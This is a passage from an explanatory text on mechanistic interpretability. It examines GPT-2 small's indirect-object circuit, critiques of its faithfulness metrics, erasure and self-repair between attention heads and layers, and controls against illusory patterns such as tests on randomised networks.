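| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

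Reversing the position alone made the model give the wrong name the higher logit, while reversing the name alone only halved the logit difference. So the S-inhibition heads mostly steer the name movers' attention away from a position, and to a lesser extent away from a particular name. Lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference, which suggests that the position is relative, something like "the name this many tokens back".

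The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but carry the position of the first, so some earlier head must have put that information there. Path patching to the S-inhibition heads' values identified four heads as the main sources. Two of them, called duplicate-token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. The other two attend from the second "John" to the token after the first, and they pass the standard test for induction heads on random tokens.

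In the two-layer model, an induction head would use this pattern to raise the logit of "went", but here its output points to the first "John". The induction heads also rely on two previous-token heads, which affect their keys. Path patching showed no significant effect through their queries on this task, although Olsson and colleagues had seen signs that induction in GPT-2 works through queries instead of keys.

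### Restoring and breaking

Wang and colleagues used path patching to break a working run, whereas Zhang and Nanda restored a corrupted one. This difference affects which heads a test can reveal in a circuit with several stages. In a run corrupted by exchanging the names, restoring the clean outputs of the four S-inhibition heads gave a score of 1.04, a full recovery. Those outputs therefore carry enough information to choose the right name. The test doesn't reveal the duplicate-token heads, because the clean S-inhibition outputs already contain what those heads contributed.

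Heimersheim and Nanda call a set of components like this a cross-section of the circuit. Finding the earlier stages requires a breaking experiment or a search further back.

Breaking, in turn, can miss parts that work side by side, such as the three name movers.

### The circuit by role

The main parts, in the order in which information passes through them, are:

| Role | Heads | Active at | Attends to | What it contributes |
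|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | First "John" | Marks "went" as following "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals the repeat and its position |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" | "went" | Signals the same thing |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |

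One duplicate-token head and two induction heads in these counts have less clear attention patterns. Eight backup name movers and the two heads that lower the right name's score bring the total to 26.

Wang and colleagues summarise the circuit as an algorithm: find all the names, discard any that repeat, and output the one that remains. They admit gaps in the evidence. For example, they didn't check the weights to confirm that the duplicate-token heads detect matching tokens, or work out how the induction heads produce a position.

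The circuit analysis also doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute. The researchers left them running whenever they tested the circuit. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts that used the same template but three different names. These averages preserved the usual grammatical information but carried nothing about which name repeats. The researchers also replaced the outputs of the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit doesn't use them. Only 1.1% of all head-position pairs kept their original outputs.

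**Faithfulness** measures how close the circuit's performance is to the full model's. The average logit difference was 3.56 for the model and 3.10 for the circuit, so the circuit recovered 87% of it.

That number is less impressive because a simpler circuit the researchers tried, with half as many heads and no backup or opposing heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's score. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a worse account of the model can score better because a circuit that leaves out some helpful heads and all the harmful ones can still match the model's total when the two omissions cancel out.

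**Completeness** was meant to catch such cases. The researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the two:

incompleteness = | logit difference of the damaged circuit − logit difference of the damaged model |

Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer and a circuit includes only one. The circuit looks faithful, but if that route is removed from both, the circuit fails and the model still works. The 26-head circuit continued to behave much like the model when the researchers removed random sets of heads or all the heads with one role, while the simpler circuit did not. But when they searched for the sets whose removal made the circuit and the model differ most, they found some that produced a gap of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several roles, and it was unclear what they had in common.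 The circuit must therefore lack something that the model can use.

**Minimality** means that the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. For each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. With its chosen set removed, each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value. This test is lenient because 1% is small and the researchers could choose the set that gave each head the largest effect.

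### How the score depends on the test

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the circuit's 87% score depends heavily on how it is measured. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections between heads, but they tested it by replacing whole outputs. When Miller and colleagues replaced only the connections outside the circuit, at the positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. They find this worrying because this test best matches how Wang and colleagues describe the circuit.

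Inserting outputs from individual three-name prompts instead of averages also lowered the score, as did ignoring token positions. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning that the circuit made the wrong name more likely than the right one.

The score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the percentage is calculated. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the score is 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, which gave a lower figure than the alternative. The circuit matched the model much better on average than on single prompts, where it was often far from the model and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Such extremes can occur when the model's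 logit difference, the denominator, is very small, but the middle half of the scores also covered a wide range.

Miller and colleagues argue that the replacement method partly defines the task. Average outputs from three-name prompts still carry the information that a name should come next, so the circuit doesn't need heads that compute it. Replacing outputs with zeros would remove this information, and the circuit would have to include whatever supplies it.

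Miller and colleagues demonstrated the point on tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In one of them, one connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Swapping in values from another input therefore changed nothing, while replacing them with zeros broke the program. An earlier comparison had tested three automatic circuit-finding methods against the circuit that is correct under zeroing, although the methods themselves used swapping, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit that is correct under swapping and applied each method to connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

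### When both names repeat

If the model discards repeated names, it should make more mistakes when both names repeat. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence about John instead reduced the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors. The prediction succeeded, though the researchers concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

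But the algorithm predicts worse than that. With both names discarded, it has nothing left to output, while the model still chose correctly about three times out of four. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on such prompts and got these logit differences:

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
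|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| "Mary" twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

On prompts that repeat both names, the original circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test's replacement procedure, which had cut off the duplicate-token heads from every repeated name except the second "John". The circuit therefore had no information that "Mary" had repeated too. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it gave "John" more than twice as much attention. The standard prompts could not have revealed that the test was in effect supplying the answer, because only "John" repeats in them.

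When the researchers restored information from the extra occurrences of "Mary", the circuit recovered a little over three-quarters of the model's logit difference. This took 10 or 20 more connections beyond the original 110, but no new heads. The same heads seem to handle both kinds of prompt, which is good evidence that the circuit is more than an artefact of 15 templates. The added connections make the circuit less accurate, which is expected because the model is less accurate too.

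We only partly understand how the model chooses between two repeated names. It does better when the right name comes first, and previous-token head 2.2 favours whichever name came first. Name order plays no part in the three-step algorithm, so the algorithm has held up less well than the list of heads that were supposed to carry it out.

### A two-head solution

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models only on this task. Each input was three names, such as "John Mary John", between a start marker and an end marker, and the model had to give the name that appeared once. The models had no MLPs or normalisation, and their residual streams had only eight dimensions.

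A model with one layer and one head learned to output one of the two names, but gave each a probability of about 0.5. With two heads of half the size, and so the same number of weights, it was right every time. One head adds the two names together, and the other adds the right name and subtracts the wrong one:

(Mary + John) + (Mary − John) = 2 × Mary

The real outputs match these directions only approximately. Still, this method differs from GPT-2's because it has no chain of heads that detect a repeated name and then redirect attention.

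Adhikari reports that the second head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two does not repeat. But in a one-layer model, the attention score at each position doesn't depend on the other names. For a given pair of names, the attention formula therefore fixes the ratio between the weights on the first two positions, whichever name comes third. Only their combined share can change. The attention maps are averages over many pairs and may suggest a direct comparison between names that the head can't make on any one input.

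Adhikari also trained a model with two layers and one head in each. Unlike the one-layer model, this one passes information from one head to the next. Removing the first layer's output from the second layer's queries cut accuracy by about 100 percentage points, and removing it from the values cut accuracy by about 93.

He suggests that circuits in large pretrained models may be more complicated than a task requires because the same parts serve many tasks. That is plausible, but his experiment is weak evidence for it. There were only 60 possible inputs, and every training batch contained all of them, so he never tested the model on a new sequence. The names were also always in the same positions, whereas GPT-2 has to find them in varied sentences, which may well take more steps.

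### What "the circuit for this task" can mean

The two-head model shows that transformers can learn different circuits for the same task. Even similar models can differ. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads acting directly on the logits did not attend to the two names. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports that the smallest sufficient set of heads in GPT-2 small is three of the four S-inhibition heads, while each of five models trained from different random seeds needs only two heads. These three heads can't complete the task alone, so this test presumably leaves much more of the model running than the test that found 26 heads.

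Models may have more in common in the directions of their residual streams than in their heads. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for such directions. In six models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5, it found a set of directions that could be used to reverse the choice of name. Models could have this in common and still use different heads to produce it.

A defensible claim about GPT-2 small has to name the prompts, the measure and the replacement method. For example, on these templates, these 26 heads recover 87% of the average logit difference when the other heads' outputs are replaced with averages from three-name prompts. The heads' separate roles are easier to defend than the percentage. Attention patterns, the OV circuit and patching all support the role given to the name movers, and two teams patching in opposite directions found that the S-inhibition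 heads steer them.

The circuit is least reliable as an explanation of individual answers, including wrong ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses it as a case study to examine whether circuits explain a model's errors. A circuit that reproduces only the model's average behavior could score well even if it fails on different prompts than the model does.

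## When a component's direct contribution misleads

The search for the names circuit began with the heads that contribute most directly to the answer, but a head's direct contribution can be a misleading measure of its importance. Later components may cancel the contribution, so a head with a large score hardly affects the output. Other components may also take over when a researcher removes a head, so a head that contributed to the answer seems not to matter. The final normalisation also introduces error into the score.

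### A head whose output later heads erase

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case of cancellation in gelu-4l, a four-layer model that Neel Nanda trained on web text and Python code. One head in the first layer writes a vector into the residual stream, and heads in the third layer remove most of it.

The problem shows up in the two-dimensional model from the first section, where the direction for "Mary" minus "John" was (−1, 2). Suppose an early head adds (0, 2) and later heads erase 90% of it:

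| Component | Adds to the stream | To Mary minus John |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Early head | (0, 2) | 4 |
| Erasing heads | (0, −1.8) | −3.6 |
| Last head | (0, 1) | 2 |
| Total | (1, 1.2) | 1.4 |

Direct logit attribution makes the early head look like the strongest supporter of "Mary" and the erasing heads look like supporters of "John". But if we remove the early head, the erasing heads add nothing because they have nothing to erase. The difference falls by only 0.4, from 1.4 to 1.0, even though the early head's direct contribution is 4. The numbers in the table are all correct, but it is a mistake to treat the rows as independent causes.

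To detect erasure, Janiak and colleagues measured how much of a head's output is still in the stream at a later point:

projection ratio = (stream · head output) / (head output · head output)

In the example, the ratio is 1 after the early head and 0.1 after the erasing heads. In gelu-4l, across 300 texts, the ratio for the first-layer head stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to the first head's output, and together they typically removed about 91% of it.

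Two vectors can point in opposite directions without one causing the other, so the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the stream that the six heads used to compute their values. The six heads stopped opposing that output, and the ratio after the third layer's attention was 0.91 instead of 0.12. This is strong evidence that they read the first head's output and write its negative. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that such erasure frees space in the stream for other information. That may be the reason here, but the experiments don't show what any component uses the vector for before it disappears.

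### The cupboard test

Janiak and colleagues then checked how erasure affects attribution. At every position in 30 texts, they split the logit difference between the model's two most likely next tokens into direct contributions. When the first head seemed to favour one token strongly, the erasing heads tended to favour the other (a correlation of −0.70). On average, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first head's apparent contribution.

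To show this more directly, the researchers picked four tokens whose unembedding directions line up with the first head's output, and wrote a prompt that leads to each. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". The first head's attribution score favoured "bottom" over "top". The researchers then replaced that head's input with unrelated text, 300 times, and its score barely changed. The same replacement greatly changed the scores of the heads with the highest direct contributions on these prompts. So the first head pushes towards "bottom" whatever the text is, rather than inferring it from the sentence about the cupboard.

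This test alone shows that the push is constant. It doesn't show that later heads erase the push, because a head could add a constant preference for "bottom" that survives to the output. The projection ratios show that little of it survives. The researchers chose the tokens to make the head look important, so we can't use the four prompts to estimate how often attribution misleads in practice. They recommend testing prompts with different right answers, so that a constant push averages out, and using activation patching alongside attribution.

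The earlier study looked at one head in one small model, but *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in much larger ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to partly cancel what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. If both contributions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so the opposition is a response to that layer.

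In the strongest directions of a layer's output, the next layer tended either to cancel a change completely or to reinforce it by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several possible meanings and the next removes the wrong ones, though they did not test this. They found no such pattern in GPT-2, so a student who practises only on GPT-2 won't see it.

### Backup heads

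Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small. These heads contribute most to choosing "Mary", yet the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%. Other heads had begun to raise the right name's logit. The researchers picked the eight that then had the largest direct contributions and called them backup name movers. Before the removal, four of them had closely resembled name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had mainly copied "John".

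Removing heads one at a time from the intact model is a poor way to find these backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers by the effect of removing each one. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed raised this figure to 94%.

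Despite their name, backup heads probably don't exist just for emergencies. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) reports that they also move names in ordinary text, with nothing removed from the model. They also began moving names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. Some heads, such as induction heads and previous-token heads, don't seem to have replacements, though the researchers describe that observation as anecdotal.

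### Negative heads and copy suppression

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 look defective in the names task because they lower the right name's logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found that head 10.7 usually helps the model on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In the names task, the name movers predict "Mary", which also appears earlier. The head can't distinguish this correct copy from a mistaken one, so it lowers the logit of "Mary" too.

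The researchers tested both circuits of the head:

- **OV circuit.** They calculated what the head writes when it attends to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most.
- **QK circuit.** They built a query from each token's unembedding direction, as if the model were predicting that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the key that matched best was the token's own.

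These tests use idealised inputs, so the researchers also ran the model on real text after deleting everything the head does except copy suppression. They measured how much this changed the output probabilities and compared it with the change from removing the head's direct contribution entirely. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect. That is an unusually complete account of a head in a real language model, although it doesn't explain how strongly the head suppresses a token in a given context.

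Copy suppression also explains part of what happens when the name movers disappear. With less of a prediction of "Mary" to suppress, the negative heads lower its logit less. Negative and backup heads respond in opposite ways, but both changes help the right name:

| Type of head | When the name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After the name movers are removed |
|---|---|---|---|
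| Negative | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit | Lowers it less |
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its logit | Raises it more |

McDougall and colleagues calculated that the two negative heads account for 39% of the compensation in this task. The backup heads are less well understood. Removing the direction for "Mary" from the signal they receive hardly changed most of them, so they must respond to something else in that signal.

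*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) goes further and argues that much apparent repair comes from opposition already present in the intact model. Removing a head then weakens the opposition to it, without any component detecting the loss. This explanation fits the negative heads well. But *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text, one after another, the backup response grew and the suppression fell almost to zero.

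### The hydra effect

Compensation also occurs between whole layers. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ran 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", through a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit with the effect of swapping in that layer's output from other prompts.

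For most layers and prompts, replacing a layer's output changed the top token's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though the replacement can also disrupt later layers. In one example, disabling attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. The researchers named this after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

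Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and also compensates, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues also give a toy model that separates erasure from self-repair, in which later components make up for the removal of an earlier one. With a direct contribution of 4, it works out as follows:

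| | Intact: component | Intact: later part | Intact: output | Removed: later part | Removed: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Removing the component leaves the output unchanged in both rows, even though the component in the second row supplied the whole answer and the one in the first row never affected it. A researcher therefore can't distinguish the two cases by ablation alone, and has to look at the later part's contribution in the intact run.

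### Measuring self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda tested whether single heads are repaired outside such narrow tasks. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. Across a million tokens of text, many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, and the researchers found the same in other model families.

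Self-repair varies a great deal around these averages. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's whole contribution on another, so that removing the head improved the prediction. A rule such as "later layers restore 70%" therefore doesn't hold for single heads on single tokens.

Some of the repair came from a few neurons in the final MLP. These neurons normally lower the right token's logit, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In Llama 7B, on the tokens where one chosen head contributed most, the strongest such neuron often made up for at least a tenth of the head's contribution. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

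### Repair by division

Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair for heads in the last layer of Pythia models, where no other head or MLP can respond. The only thing left to change is the divisor in the final normalisation. A head's output often points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter and the divisor smaller. Everything that remains is then scaled up. If S is the divisor before the removal and S′ the divisor after it,

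change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, whereas it would change by −0.5 if the divisor stayed fixed. Shrinking the divisor by about 2% therefore offsets more than half of the effect of removing the head.

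Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They treat the figure as rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values to get it. Zero ablation makes the problem worse. Zero-ablating one last-layer head sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to it. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor fixed during the experiment.

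By the same formula, a logit difference is usually less affected. If "Mary" leads "John" by 3, the first term is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 instead of 0.3.

### GPT-2 without layer normalisation

Direct logit attribution avoids this complication by holding the divisor at its value from the original run. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared attribution with the effect of subtracting a head's output from the final stream and recalculating the divisor. For the correct token's logit in GPT-2 small, the two differed on average by 49% of the recalculated effect, with a wide margin of error (30–66%).

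Whether a fixed divisor counts as an error depends on the question. It makes the contributions add up to the logit the model produced. Recalculating the divisor instead shows what would happen if each head's output were removed at the end, but the contributions then no longer add up to that logit.

Baroni and colleagues then replaced the model's changing divisor with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2 and raised the loss by only about 0.03 to 0.1 on their filtered test set. In GPT-2 small, the discrepancy fell from 49% in the original to exactly zero in the new version. The zero was guaranteed because the two calculations are the same when the divisor is constant, so the informative result is the original 49%.

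They expected the change to help attribution patching as well. This method uses gradients to estimate the results of many activation patches at once:

estimated effect = gradient × (clean value − corrupted value)

Attribution patching needs only three passes through the model instead of a separate run for every patch, but it assumes that the output changes in a straight line between the two activation values. Researchers had often blamed normalisation for the method's errors. On 480 prompts from the names task, the estimates were no more accurate without normalisation, so the errors probably come from other non-linear steps, such as the softmax in attention or the MLPs.

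Removing normalisation also revealed a kind of component that attribution can overlook. Some neurons in GPT-2 medium's last MLP affect all logits about equally, so they contribute almost nothing to any logit difference. They still affect the model's confidence by changing the number that normalisation divides by. Replacing their activations with averages raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

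The modified models are overconfident, and the largest did so badly on a few unusual texts that its average loss on one test set reached 130. Someone who finds a mechanism in a modified model still has to check whether the original GPT-2 uses it.

### When disagreement is informative

The direct effect keeps everything else as it was in the original run, while the total effect lets every later part recalculate its output. The total effect minus the direct effect is the adjustment, which is what the later parts and the normalisation add or take away in response. In Rushing and Nanda's example, the total effect of −0.2 is a direct effect of −0.5 plus an adjustment of 0.3. None of these numbers measures what would happen if the model's weights could also change, as they did in the translation models while Voita and colleagues shut off attention heads.

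The direct effect can even have the wrong sign. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that a later head might cancel more than a component contributed, so a component that appears to help the answer actually hurts it.

A disagreement between the direct and total effects is worth interpreting if it passes two checks. It should largely remain when the researcher holds the divisor fixed and uses a different kind of ablation, since otherwise it may come from the intervention. And the changes in particular later components should account for it. Comparing those components before and after the removal then suggests the cause:

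| Direct effect | Total effect | Later components before removal | After removal | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Push the other way | Push back less | Erasure or suppression |
| Large | Small | Contribute little | Contribute more | Backup |
| Large | Small | Any | Do not change | Normalisation |
| Small | Large | Help the answer | Help less | The component works through them |

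More than one cause can apply at once, as with the name movers, whose removal both weakens the negative heads and activates the backups.

Self-repair is often only a limited problem for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda note that a researcher usually needs to know only whether a component matters, and that a few components tend to matter far more than the rest. Partial repair seldom hides those components and is more likely to affect borderline heads. On a narrow set of prompts, however, repair can be complete, so even an important head may appear to do nothing.

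## Convincing patterns in random models and narrow datasets

Self-repair can make a researcher miss a real mechanism, but researchers can also see a mechanism where the model has learned none. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) give two examples from their own work. They studied how language models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog, by reading attention maps and by predicting the properties of words from their embeddings. Both methods are established, but they ended up trusting neither.

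### What survived shuffling and noise

The researchers searched every head's attention maps for lines between words such as "Labradoodle" and "dog". When they shuffled the token embeddings, swapped positions or added noise to the attention scores, the maps still seemed to follow the structure of language. They also found that by the middle layers, the vector at each position no longer pointed in nearly the same direction as its token's embedding. They concluded that a line in a deep layer doesn't connect two words.

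This would add a good deal to the older dispute over attention, but they give no figures and don't say how many maps they judged or what counted as structured. The change of direction is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a token's embedding is (1, 0) and later layers add (0, 3). The stream is then (1, 3), which still contains the whole embedding, but its cosine similarity to the embedding is only 1/√10 ≈ 0.32, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

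The second half does have numbers. Psychologists have compiled lists of the properties people associate with everyday words. Abdelhalim and colleagues trained small models to predict these properties from BERT's embeddings, then repeated the exercise with properties assigned to words at random and with pure noise. The first two rows use an F1 score for the ten strongest predictions, and the last uses a rank correlation:

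| List of properties | Real | Shuffled | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae (541 words) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan (4,436 words) | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Binder (535 words) | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

In Abdelhalim and colleagues' table, the shuffled lists score only 33% to 41% as high as the real ones, and noise scores almost nothing. This contradicts their statement that the shuffled lists scored nearly as well as the real ones. The table supports the milder conclusion that a sizeable part of the score comes from the shape of the lists, such as how few properties each word has. Reporting the score of 0.25 without the shuffled control would therefore overstate what the embeddings contain.

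In another test, they replaced each word's correct category with a random one, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. They conclude that the method is insensitive to meaning. But they left all the other properties intact, so the score could fall only by the amount the categories had contributed.

### One neuron, several meanings

A pattern can also be real in one dataset and absent from another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested maximally activating examples, the texts that activate a neuron most strongly. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, two collections from Wikipedia, and novels. For each sentence, they saved the 768 numbers that the last layer produces at the special first token. They call each of these entries a neuron, though it belongs to the residual stream, not an MLP.

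The sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly differed between datasets. In the Quora data, they were questions about what songs mean. In one of the Wikipedia collections, they began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Any one of these lists would have suggested a convincing label for the neuron.

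To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on one neuron | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest in a random direction | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Each neuron also showed 2.5 different patterns on average across the four datasets.

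This result requires only that similar sentences have similar vectors and that each dataset covers just part of the space. For example, suppose the vectors have two entries. Among the Quora questions, those about songs lie near (5, 1), and all the others have a first entry below 4. Among the Wikipedia sentences, those about battles lie near (5, −6), and the rest have a lower first entry. Ranking each dataset by the first entry puts songs at the top of one list and battles at the top of the other, although that entry represents neither. The top sentences share a topic because sentences at the edge of a dataset tend to lie close together, and sentences that lie close together tend to be similar.

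BERT seems to meet both conditions. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector with high accuracy, and the top sentences lay closer to their neighbourhood when annotators had seen a pattern. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 in 25.

Some neurons do track the same thing across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's value, then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Ranking the five groups by how common the word is can give 120 different orders, only two of which are steady trends, so chance would produce one 1.7% of the time. In single datasets, 23–30% of the neuron–word pairs had a steady trend, but only 1.9% had one in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would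 produce, but most of the trends found in a single dataset did not appear in all four.

They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Their five groups also suggest reading sentences from a neuron's whole activation range instead of only the top ten.

### Untrained networks as a control

Another control is to run the method on the same data using a network with random weights. If the method finds the same pattern there, finding it in a trained network is no evidence that training produced it.

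In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing so many places at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the lesson to language models and proposes a test. Run the whole analysis on the trained network, repeat it on B networks with random weights, and calculate

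p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, of which three match the trained one, p is 4/101 ≈ 0.04. If none match, it is 1/101 ≈ 0.01.

The researchers used this test on linear probes. Probes classified film reviews as positive or negative well above chance at every layer of BERT, but the results were not statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomised copies at any layer. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the randomised copies.

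A random network can do so well because it still gives "terrible" its own vector and passes it on in a scrambled but fairly consistent form. The probe then learns from the labelled reviews which vectors go with negative ones. The words already carry this information, so comparing BERT with its random copies measures what the trained layers add. They may add something even though the difference wasn't statistically significant, since BERT's advantage grew in the later layers and a larger test might have confirmed it.

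A third experiment tested how much a model's layers add to its word embeddings. The researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160M and copies that kept its trained embeddings but had random layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end. So the model's layers do learn something about geography, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

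One objection is that such failures call for better methods instead of more statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues in response that many of these better methods, including probes with limited capacity, are themselves statistical remedies. It exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to sparse autoencoders. They trained these on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on three randomised versions of each:

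- the model as it was before any training
- a version with new random weights throughout, matched to the trained ones in mean and variance
- a version with random layers but the trained embeddings

They also ran the trained model with fresh noise in place of every token's embedding, so no word had a consistent vector. This version should fail.

To score a direction found by an autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of the direction based on texts that activated it. The model then used the description to judge which marks were correct in texts with some tokens marked. On the largest model, descriptions from the randomised versions scored about as well as those from the trained one, while the noise version scored close to chance. On the smallest model, the randomised versions scored worse.

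The random networks mostly reproduced directions that respond to a single token. One direction from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or Asics shoes. Another, from a randomised version, responded to "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Such directions are easy to describe correctly, so their descriptions score well.

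Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each direction's activity spread across different tokens. The spread grew in the later layers of the trained model but stayed lower in the randomised versions. Only the trained model had directions that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. This difference was not visible in the usual average score.

The finding is therefore stronger evidence against the score than against sparse autoencoders, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite two earlier studies in which the trained and random models differed clearly, one on single-layer transformers and one on models that play chess. They suspect that text is unusual because rare words already correspond to meaningful concepts before any network processes them.

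### Several circuits for one behaviour

An explanation that passes all these controls may still not be the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough for them to check every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or by checking for "first without second" and "second without first" and accepting either.

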